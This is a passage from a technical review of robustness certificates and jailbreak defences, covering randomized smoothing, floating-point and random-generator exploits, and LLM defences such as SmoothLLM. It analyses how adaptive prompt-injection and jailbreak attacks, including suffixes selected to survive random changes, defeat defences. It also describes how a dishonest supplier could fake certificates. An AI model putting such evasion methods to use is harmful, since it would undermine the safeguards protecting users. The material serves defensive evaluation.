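Here this gives a true probability of about 1 in 10 million, roughly seven times smaller than the limit. At 1,000 tries a second, a random search would still succeed within a day or so. But the probability shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. For a picture twice as wide and twice as high, with the boundary still at a tenth of the radius, it falls below 1 in 10²⁸.

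An attacker who knows the classifier can find a way across the boundary without searching. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is perpendicular to the boundary, so a single step of just over 0.1 along that line, about a tenth of the permitted length, crosses the boundary. An attacker who sees only the scores can work out all the weights with 3,073 queries.

A test for most perturbations would approve this input at any tolerance above 1 in 70 million. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, however, the noisy copies have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the important direction, five times the distance to the boundary, so about 42% of them land on the wrong side. The winning class keeps a share of Φ(0.1/0.5), or 57.9%, and the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) converts that share into a certified radius of 0.1. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged and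 certifies the exact distance to the boundary. Only sampling reduces the certified radius, typically to 0.094 with 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001.

Sutton and colleagues suggest that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. Sutton's 2024 lecture, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, includes Cohen and colleagues' paper among its examples of certification with noise. The objection is correct for noise of a fixed total length, because such noise reaches less far in any one direction as the dimension grows. Cohen and colleagues instead fix the size of the noise in each value, so its reach in any one direction stays the same. Sutton and colleagues advise care with perturbations whose size is fixed per value, because their total length grows with the dimension.

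### Random and chosen changes to trained networks

Trained networks have curved boundaries, so the calculation needs checking by experiment. Sutton and colleagues used a simple gradient attack to look for a small change to each image that would fool a network. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to two, five or ten times as long as that change. For ImageNet, they report only the ten-times limit. The table shows the attack's success rate on correctly classified test images, and the share of fooled images for which at least one random perturbation also succeeded.

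| Dataset | Gradient attack | Random, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguish two classes. Even 2,000 random changes, each twice as long as the attack's, almost never included one that caused an error.

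In the last column, 2,000 draws at ten times the length fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 40.57% of images. If the boundaries were flat, the figure would be about 0.003%. Real boundaries must therefore be curved, or closer than the ones the attack found. The attack searched only one direction per image, so it could easily have missed a nearer boundary. Individual random draws still rarely succeeded. In one of Sutton's examples, 83 of 2,000 draws fooled the network on a picture of a cat, although they changed some pixel values by more than the whole range from black to white.

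Random tests do detect inputs that lie very close to a boundary, as happens when two classes have no gap between them. As the dimension grows, random perturbations move inputs a shorter distance toward the boundary, but typical inputs also get closer to it at the same rate, so random tests continue to find errors. Sutton and colleagues show this and conclude that random tests miss a classifier's weakness because of the gap between classes.

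In this model, an attacker may also need only one perturbation for a whole class of inputs. If a perturbation pushes one input past the boundary by a fixed margin, the probability that it works on another input of the same class approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

A defender also cannot rely on random noise to undo an attack. If the attacker moves an input 0.1 past the flat boundary, random noise of length 1 moves it back across about once in 70 million draws.

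Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images. Even heavy noise didn't make the networks much harder to attack, and it lowered their accuracy considerably. But the researchers added noise only during training, so their result applies to networks used without smoothing's vote.

### Defences that hid their errors

Rare errors can be hard to find. Suppose a classifier errs on only one image in the attack set, and its behaviour on other images gives no clue to which one. An attacker can then do no better than blind search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept that a defence can be secure, as ciphers are, because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They don't accept this argument for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day.

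The share of harmful perturbations is tiny for both the single hidden image and the flat boundary, so a certificate based on that share can't distinguish a classifier that is hard to attack from one that a single gradient step defeats.

Many early defences made errors harder to find without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine lacked proofs, but their designers claimed that they resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven made gradients useless for guiding an attack, sometimes unintentionally. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9% without the adversarial training that some of them added. The attacks partially defeated the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. One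 of the two remaining defences, a form of adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues recommend random search as a check on such tests. If 100,000 or more random samples include an adversarial example where a gradient attack finds none, the gradient attack isn't working properly, and its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires a different attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier case in which adaptive attackers evaded all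 ten methods tested for detecting adversarial examples.

These reviews cover defences without proofs, and Athalye and colleagues deliberately left out two that had them, so the failures are not evidence against certificates. But they show how often attackers who study a defence find errors its designers missed.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

Most recent comparisons involve language models. In prompt injection, a common threat, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Many researchers test defences on a fixed list of known attacks. The list works like a sample of past attacks, so the result predicts future performance only if new attacks resemble old ones.

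Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Original evaluations of most of them found attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that work by emphasising the user's own instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario.

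Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also chose the twelve defences themselves, whereas Athalye and colleagues took every defence from one conference that met their criteria. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary attacker would achieve against a typical defence.

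Other tests found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack against each of several defences and averaged the success rates. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive attacks through.

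The same pattern appears in privacy research. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attackers who try to work out what data went into a language model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. One defence, which removes revealing pieces, reduced a naive attacker's score to 0.548, but attackers who accounted for the defence scored 0.694.

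Fixed attacks are much more dangerous than random noise because someone designed each of them to work. If tests with fixed attacks underestimate the harm an adaptive attacker can do, tests with random perturbations probably underestimate it by more.

### Attackers with little access

Many real attackers can't see a model's weights and can submit only a few queries before someone notices. Defenders of probabilistic guarantees can reply that these attackers are unlikely to find a rare error. In the flat-boundary example, ten random tries would have about a 1 in 7 million chance of finding one.

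But an attacker with little access can do better than guess. In the same example, a perturbation of length 1 crosses the boundary whenever it moves the input more than 0.1 in the right direction, so the attacker's aim can be off by up to 84 degrees. The attacker may well find a direction that close by using a different model trained for a similar task. This helps explain how Zhang and colleagues could compute attacks on public image encoders and fool production models they had no access to.

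*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attacker of this intermediate kind, who targets AI systems that browse the web. He knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights, and he gets at most ten rounds of queries. He can't use what he learns from one page or defence on another. Real attackers don't have this restriction, so a defence that passes this test could still fail against one who reuses what he learned elsewhere.

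Limits on attackers make a difference. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents that use add-on skills, and gives attackers three rounds to refine their attacks against the finished guard. Attacks on private data succeeded 8.3% of the time with the guard and 43.3% without it. Attacks that tamper with a skill's specification still succeeded 43.3% of the time with the guard, compared with 53.3% without it.

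The reply is therefore strongest when an attacker has no similar model to practise on, learns little from each query and can't try often. Even then, a defender should measure how often such attackers succeed, because their success rate can differ from the failure rate under random noise.

### Disturbances without an attacker

Nobody chooses the rounding errors and other disturbances that *PROVEN* deals with, so the argument from engineered attacks doesn't apply to them. Zhao's view that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in benign settings is reasonable here, but the defender still has to choose the right distribution. Sutton and colleagues point out that natural changes in the environment can spoil an adversarial example, while random noise almost never does. This suggests that the two affect networks differently, so a certificate for independent noise may not cover rain or glare.

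Even without malice, a person's inputs may not behave like random draws. Someone who keeps retouching a legitimate advertisement until an automatic filter accepts it is searching for the filter's errors.

### The cost of guarding against absent attackers

Worst-case protection can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs even if no one ever attacks. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 9 points on unaltered images and raised it by about 46 points on attacked ones, compared with training for most perturbations. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training leads to less harm overall only when attackers alter more than about 17% of the images. If an error caused by an attacker is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

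Both thresholds assume that the gain on attacked images holds against stronger attacks. They also treat the share of attacked images as fixed, but a system that is easy to fool may attract more attackers.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends worst-case certificates but acknowledges doubts about their practical value. Companies continue to deploy vulnerable models, and few use certified defences. The usual attack sets also allow arbitrary changes to every part of an input, which an attacker can make only with complete control over what the model receives. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that certification offers a way out of the cycle in which stronger attacks defeat each new defence.

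They also argue that there is no theoretical trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability if inputs with different labels are well separated. This is compatible with Zhang and Sun's estimates that the best possible worst-case accuracy is well below the best ordinary accuracy, because those estimates depend on classes that overlap. Better training may remove most of the loss of accuracy where people can label inputs without hesitation, but some will remain where the labels themselves are uncertain.

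### Settling the question for one deployment

Defenders can start to judge whether random draws are a fair model of their attackers by checking who supplies the inputs. If every input comes from the defender's own sensors and nobody can tamper with the scene, the failure rate under realistic disturbances is the right measure. If outsiders supply inputs, the defender has to find out what those outsiders stand to gain, how many queries they can make and whether they have access to a similar model.

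The defender can then test the system with skilled attackers who have the same knowledge and number of queries as the expected opponent, and compare their success rate with that of random perturbations. If the two rates are close, treating attackers as random is a reasonable approximation for this system. If the attackers do much better, the random failure rate is a poor measure of security. The defender can use logs of past attacks and an estimate of the harm from each error to judge whether worst-case protection is worth the lost accuracy.

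*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar plan for tools that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The attacker knows the tool's policy, and the testers record how much useful work the agent still does and how often it has to ask for approval. If the success rate of strong, optimised attacks is near zero, that would be evidence that these tools are safer than earlier defences. A high success rate would mean the tools' reported figures don't measure security.

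Mangal and colleagues note that measured robustness depends on when the test took place and which attacks it used. A worst-case certificate depends on neither, so the case for one is strongest where outsiders choose the inputs and a single error would do serious harm.

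## Does the noise stay random against an informed attacker?

The failure probability of an alpha-probable certificate comes from a calculation about the certification noise. If the real noise differs from what the calculation assumes, false certificates can be far more common than the stated 0.1%. For smoothing, the calculation needs four conditions:

- Every draw comes from the stated distribution, independently of the others.
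- The noise does not depend on the input.
- The defender draws fresh noise for each query.
- The attacker commits to an input before he can know the noise.

Zargarbashi and colleagues state the last two explicitly. Their attacker is "unaware of the random seed" when choosing a perturbation, and the defender draws new noise for each query. They add that the defender therefore needn't keep one seed secret forever.

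The base classifier must also treat every call alike. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. At 100,000 noisy copies per input, about ten inputs would be certified as class 0, and the classifier would then return 1 for those same inputs.

### Certifying again until it works

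Suppose a vulnerable input has a 0.001 chance of a false certificate on each run. A caller who repeats the run 1,000 times with independent noise gets at least one false certificate with probability up to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

After 5,000 runs, the figure is 99.3%. A company that wants good results for its model could do this, as could an attacker who wants a certificate for a tampered image. Repetition does no harm if the input is robust at the claimed radius, because no run can then produce a false claim.

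A defender who fixes the number of runs in advance can divide the permitted failure probability among them. If each of 1,000 runs fails with probability at most one in a million, the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.001. The much stricter limit on each run barely reduces the certified radius.

The defender often doesn't know in advance how many attempts it will take. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that if 100,000 samples give an unclear result, the defender can't draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the whole permitted failure probability. He proposes confidence sequences, series of bounds that all hold together with the stated probability, however long sampling continues. In one version, the defender updates the bound only when the number of samples reaches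 a power of two. Check k gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted failure probability, so the first gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than 1.

The 17th check comes at 131,072 samples and gets 1/306 of the total allowed error probability. If σ = 0.5 and all copies agree, the certified radius is about 1.86, compared with 1.94 for a single planned test of the same size. In return, the defender can stop as soon as the answer is clear, which for some inputs happens after very few samples.

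The same arithmetic applies to many inputs certified once each. Across 10,000 inputs, a failure probability of 0.001 allows at most ten false certificates on average, and reaches ten only if every input is vulnerable. If the defender uses the same noise for all the inputs, the average is still at most ten, but the failures can coincide. In the extreme case, one batch in 1,000 contains 10,000 false certificates and the rest contain none. Dividing the failure probability among the inputs keeps the chance of any false certificate in the batch to at most 0.001, even with shared noise.

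### Fixed and leaked seeds

Most programs compute their noise from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. An attacker who knows the seed can compute the noise too, so the sampled vote becomes a known function of the image. He can search on his own computer for an input on which these particular draws mislead the procedure, then submit only that input. The 0.001 limit doesn't cover this, because it applies to inputs chosen without knowledge of the noise. With fresh noise, each attempt would require a query, which the defender could count.

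Fresh noise also has a drawback, because an attacker gets another chance each time they resubmit an image. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this kind of randomness can make a defence less secure than a deterministic version, and they recommend avoiding it where possible if attackers know the defence. A smoothed classifier can't avoid sampling altogether, but the defender could compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. The attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel by one intensity level.

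### Tampered generators

The noise can be wrong even if the seed is secret. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that an attacker who tampers with the random number generator can make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. The failure probability doesn't account for this attack, because the defender calculates it assuming that the generator works properly.

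Dahiya and colleagues recall a precedent from cryptography, in which the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in a random number generator that became part of an official standard and the default in a commercial cryptography library. They want NIST to update its randomness tests for machine learning, where developers usually take random numbers from whatever software library or cloud service they use and rarely check whether the noise is actually Gaussian.

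### The dispute over rounding

Even a generator that no one has tampered with produces numbers with limited precision. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. They also round the result of each operation, whereas the smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, claimed that attackers could exploit the difference. They certified images of the digits 0 and 1 with a failure probability of 0.001, then tried 1,000 slightly different attacks on each image, all within its certified radius. The table shows the share of certified images on which at least one attack changed the vote.

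| σ | 100 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Most of these rates are far above 0.1%. But Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suspect sampling luck, because Jin and colleagues seem to have counted a simple majority for the wrong class as a success. If the right class has a true share of 65% on every attacked image, it loses a vote of 100 copies about once in 1,350 tries. An attacker making 1,000 attempts would then have about an even chance of getting a wrong vote without any rounding error.

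The table fits this explanation. The success rate fell at every noise level when more copies were used, and using more copies reduces sampling luck but does not affect rounding errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that rounding breaks smoothing certificates.

Voráček and Hein have a stronger counterexample. Smoothing relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar images. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, some results become impossible, and which ones depends on the original value. A noisy copy can therefore carry traces of the image it came from. Voráček and Hein estimate that the noisy copies of a typical CIFAR-10 image have almost no overlap with those of some other image at most two colour steps away in each value. The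 probability that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is only about 2 in 10 million.

They designed a base classifier that detects these traces. In a one-dimensional example, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier gave a different answer 0.82 away. They also sorted CIFAR-10's classes into two groups and built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Running the procedure again with new noise would not expose these failures, because unlucky noise samples don't cause them. A dishonest company could build such a classifier into an ordinary network to fake its results on a known test set.

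### A sound procedure and its cost

To fix this, Voráček and Hein propose giving the base classifier only noisy values rounded to whole colour steps, which removes the traces. Their procedure draws each rounded value directly, rather than adding noise and then rounding, by comparing a random whole number with thresholds computed in advance to high precision. The guarantee then requires only fair coin tosses. In the one-dimensional example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct.

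On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy under the sound and standard procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein found no substantial differences for any ordinary model they tested, which suggests that rounding rarely matters unless someone designs a model to exploit it. The time per image depends on whether the defender reuses the noise:

| Dataset and noisy copies | Standard | Sound, same noise for all images | Sound, fresh noise |
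|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

The extra computation that Voráček and Hein call negligible is negligible only when noise is reused. Reuse is acceptable for a fixed test set, where nobody chooses the images after seeing the noise. A public service that certifies any image it receives needs fresh noise, and at these speeds it would take about three times as long on CIFAR-10 and fifteen times as long on ImageNet. Voráček and Hein regard the slower sampling as an implementation issue, so better code might reduce the difference.

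Their experiments also assumed that the coin was fair, relying on a standard software library to produce independent random integers. The procedure removes errors caused by rounding, but not those caused by a tampered random number generator.

### Rounding in deterministic certificates

Deterministic certificates need no noise, so they avoid the problems with repeated runs, seeds and generators, but they still depend on arithmetic. Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples for 9,671 images of handwritten digits, then used a verifier based on an optimisation solver to check whether each image was robust at exactly the distance of its adversarial example. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images (15.83%) as robust. A second verifier, tested on a much smaller network, was wrong on 2.6%.

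Some of these errors come from measuring the attack's length with ordinary rounding. For linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the highest attack success rate was 23.24% with ordinary rounding but only 0.16% with a cautious upper limit on the length. In one violation, the attack's length differed from the certified radius of about 333.6 only in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outward. This stopped their attacks on randomly generated linear classifiers.

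In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier whose calculations are exact and formally verified. It bounds how fast a network's output can change, but assumes the network itself runs without rounding. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for any test image at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3.

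The result changed when he assumed that an adversary controls the network's weights. He altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew enormously while their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved most of the handwritten digits, but 0.25% of its certificates for them were false. The false share was 2.5% for pictures of clothing and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The true rates may be higher because the search could have missed some false certificates.

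Murray's own certifier also bounds the network's rounding error throughout the attack set. It rejected every certificate he had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per input. It certified nearly as many correctly classified inputs as before, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. So far it covers only fairly simple networks.

Other verifiers have similar faults. Le and Cao cite a benchmark for floating-point errors on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong, and a 2025 competition in which the same verification gave different results on different hardware. The evidence suggests that rounding is a minor risk for both smoothing and deterministic methods if the model was trained honestly, but a serious one if its supplier wants to cheat.

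### What an auditor can check

Some faults are visible in the code. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* describes an audit of the released software for a smoothing method called AuditVotes. The program discarded low-confidence predictions and then calculated the winning label's share of those that remained, but the proof in the accompanying manuscript requires that label's share of all noisy copies. For example, if 60,000 of 100,000 copies pass the filter and 57,000 of those are labelled "cat", the program uses 95% instead of 57%. At σ = 0.5, and ignoring sampling error, that raises the certified radius from 0.09 to 0.82. An auditor can also check in the code whether the base classifier keeps state between calls, how the program divides the failure probability among repeated tests and whether it allows for rounding.

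Rerunning the certification can expose a radius that was certified by lucky noise draws. If the claimed radius is false, a fresh run has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying it again, however many times the defender tried before publishing. The auditor should fix the radius in advance and use their own random number generator, which also protects against tampering with the defender's. A failed rerun doesn't prove fraud, because a true claim close to the limit can miss the threshold by chance.

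Live systems are harder to audit. The defender can record the seed for each query and hand over the records later, which lets the auditor recompute past certificates and spot reused seeds. This is safe only if old seeds reveal nothing about future ones. Cryptographic generators protect better than ordinary ones because they typically combine a hardware source with a computed sequence, and an attacker has to defeat both. But the auditor can't tell from the records whether they are complete or whether an outsider knew a seed before the query arrived. Users have to rely on the defender's access controls and honesty for both.

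## Does the certified set contain the attacks that come?

A certificate covers only the attacks in its stated set, so an attack outside the set may succeed even if the proof is correct. For images, the set is usually a ball around the input. Choosing a set is harder for language models, because the attacker often writes the whole prompt and has no original text to stay close to. Several defences against jailbreaks still offer guarantees, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about what attacks look like.

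### How SmoothLLM votes

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that jailbreak suffixes, strings of odd-looking characters added to a harmful request, are fragile. GCG, a program that uses a model's gradients to search for such suffixes, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to the language model Vicuna. Randomly changing 10% of the suffixes' characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

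SmoothLLM uses this by taking a vote over the answers to randomly altered copies of a prompt. It alters characters throughout each copy, since the defender doesn't know where a suffix might be. A separate program, the judge, labels each answer harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if more than half are harmful.

Let p be the probability that one altered copy produces a harmless answer. With ten copies, at least five answers must be harmless. The binomial formula behind SmoothLLM's guarantee adds up the probabilities of these outcomes, which the table shows for two values of p.

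| Harmless answers out of 10 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.64% | 20.07% |
| 6 | 8.81% | 11.15% |
| 7 | 20.13% | 4.25% |
| 8 | 30.20% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 26.84% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 10.74% | 0.01% |
| Defence succeeds | 99.4% | 36.7% |

More copies help only if p is above one half. With p = 0.4, raising the number of copies from 10 to 100 lowers the chance of success from 36.7% to about 2.7%. The guarantee therefore depends on p, which is an assumed input to the formula.

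### The assumption behind p

Robey and colleagues calculate p by assuming that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Then p is the probability that at least k random changes fall within the suffix.

In attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters (about 10%) in each copy of the prompt, an average of nine fall in the suffix. For a suffix with k = 8, p is 0.78, and ten copies block the attack with probability 99.0%. For a suffix with k = 12, p is only 0.09, and the defence succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who finds a suffix that survives four more changes can therefore defeat the defence almost every time.

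The defender chooses how many characters to alter but not k, which is a property of the attack. Altering more characters would protect against suffixes that can survive more changes, but it would also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. Even with 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When SmoothLLM alters many characters, models also tend to reply that the question makes no sense, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

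In tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the jailbreak in fluent text. Robey and colleagues designed the defence for suffix attacks such as GCG, and the k-unstable assumption describes those attacks much better than PAIR's.

The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive attack. Because SmoothLLM has no usable gradients, the attack optimises suffixes against a simplified imitation of it and then uses them on the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This shows that one way of adapting GCG fails, but it does not bound k for suffixes found by other means.

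### When the assumption may fail

*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, published in November 2025, tested the assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2 with jailbreaks for 500 harmful requests. Success rates declined gradually as more characters changed, and levelled off above zero. The paper therefore relaxes the assumption. Once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack may still work with probability at most ε. This gives a lower limit on p:

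p ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[ at least k changes fall within the suffix ].

Setting ε to zero restores the original assumption. In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants to block GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 with probability 95%, and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted success rate after k changes is

0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which first falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. At least six of the changes fall within the suffix with probability 97.8%, so p is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%.

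The paper recommends ten copies. By its own formula, two copies would block the attack with probability 99.5%, and ten with probability 99.998%. The guarantee therefore depends less on the number of copies than on how often an attack survives the alterations. If a new attack survived on 60% of sufficiently altered copies instead of 5%, the guaranteed probability of blocking it with ten copies would be only about 34%.

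ε is defined for a single suffix, as how often that suffix still works after random changes. But the fitted curve comes from success rates pooled over many attacks. A pooled rate of 5% could mean that each of 100 attacks works on 5% of its altered copies, in which case a vote of ten copies stops practically all of them. It could also mean that five attacks work on every altered copy and the other 95 never work, and then those five get through however many copies the defender makes. The measured ε is the same in both cases, but the 99.998% guarantee is true for every attack only in the first.

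The figure appears to describe only the defender's random changes, but it also depends on an assumption about how attacks differ from one another. The threat model doesn't remove this problem, because although the attacker can't see the random seeds or react to the altered copies during a run, he can still test many suffixes in advance and keep those that best withstand random changes.

The paper argues that the original version relies on "overly conservative worst-case assumptions", while measured success rates let organisations choose a risk they can accept. Replacing an assumption that the data contradict is an improvement. But the original assumption doesn't err on the side of caution, because it supposes that sufficiently altered attacks always fail, and any ε above zero lowers the promised protection. The new figure is more realistic for attacks like those measured, and a defender who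 expects the same attacks from the same tools can reasonably use it. The paper's tests covered only models with seven billion parameters.

### Two smoothing defences from 2026

Unlike SmoothLLM, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) aims for a guarantee that covers every attack in a defined set. The attacker may change up to R tokens of the user's text, but not the application's template around it. The defence hides a random share of the text's tokens from the model, checks whether the model would refuse or comply, repeats this with new random selections and takes a vote. The researchers call the certificate deterministic, but they estimate the vote from 100,000 random samples at 99.9% confidence, so a valid certificate of this kind would be alpha-probable, with alpha = 0.999.

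The proof compares the original text with one in which r tokens differ. If the defence keeps k of the text's n tokens, the chance that it hides all r changed ones is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

When it hides all of them, the model receives the same input with or without the attack and gives the same answer. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − ρ, the attacker might change the answer every time. That could take up to 1 − ρ from the leading answer's vote share and add the same amount to its rival's, so the leader is safe if it leads by more than 2(1 − ρ).

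The proof requires a lead above 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem as printed requires only 1 − 2ρ. In the recommended setting, the defence keeps 70% of the tokens, so it hides a single changed token only 30% of the time (ρ = 0.3). The proof then requires a lead above 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1. The proof therefore can't certify the defence against even one changed token in this setting, and the average certified radius of 14.6 tokens reported for GCG attacks does not follow. Even the printed condition would allow a radius of at most seven tokens with 100,000 samples.

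A valid version would have to hide far more of the text. If the defence keeps 10% of the tokens, the proof's condition can hold for up to six changed tokens in a long prompt. But with 10% kept, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 34.2%, compared with 67.9% with 70% kept. Guessing scores 25%. The proof also compares texts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted ones, which shift everything after them. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless include insertions in their threat model.

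They report that the defence reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The error in the theorem doesn't affect that measurement, but without a valid certificate, the result is evidence only about the attacks they tried.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) extends SmoothLLM. The defence alters random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy as readable text, for example by paraphrasing it or correcting the spelling, before the model answers. The rewriting helps the model handle ordinary requests that the random changes have garbled.

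The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. To block an attack with probability 99% using ten copies, the theorem requires the model to refuse each altered copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln 100 / 20) = 0.98.

Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but by the exact binomial formula a refusal probability of only about 0.78 is enough. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that the model will refuse altered copies this often. They assume that the refusal probability rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that they alter, and call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't ensure that the quantity rises at all.

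In their own tests, the refusal rate for some attacks is evidently below the required level. The table gives PAIR's success rate when the attacker adapts it to each defence.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, best version | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| Erase-and-Check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

Disrupt-and-rectify clearly improves on SmoothLLM, but the attack still succeeds 22% of the time, so the protection falls far short of a 99% guarantee. Erase-and-Check resists the attack better but interferes more with ordinary use. On a test of following instructions, Vicuna scored 19.3% with Erase-and-Check and 36.7% with the best version of disrupt-and-rectify. Lin and colleagues therefore have a good case that their method is a practical compromise, but their case for calling it guaranteed is weak.

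### An audit of the assumptions

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, examined six defences in August 2026. Before inspecting the results, they wrote down the assumption each defence depends on and predicted what the data would look like if that assumption failed. They then ran the defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and collected 13,800 records.

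The 100 single-message jailbreaks came mostly from public sources. They were fluent text with no odd suffix to remove, and nobody had adapted them to the defences. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

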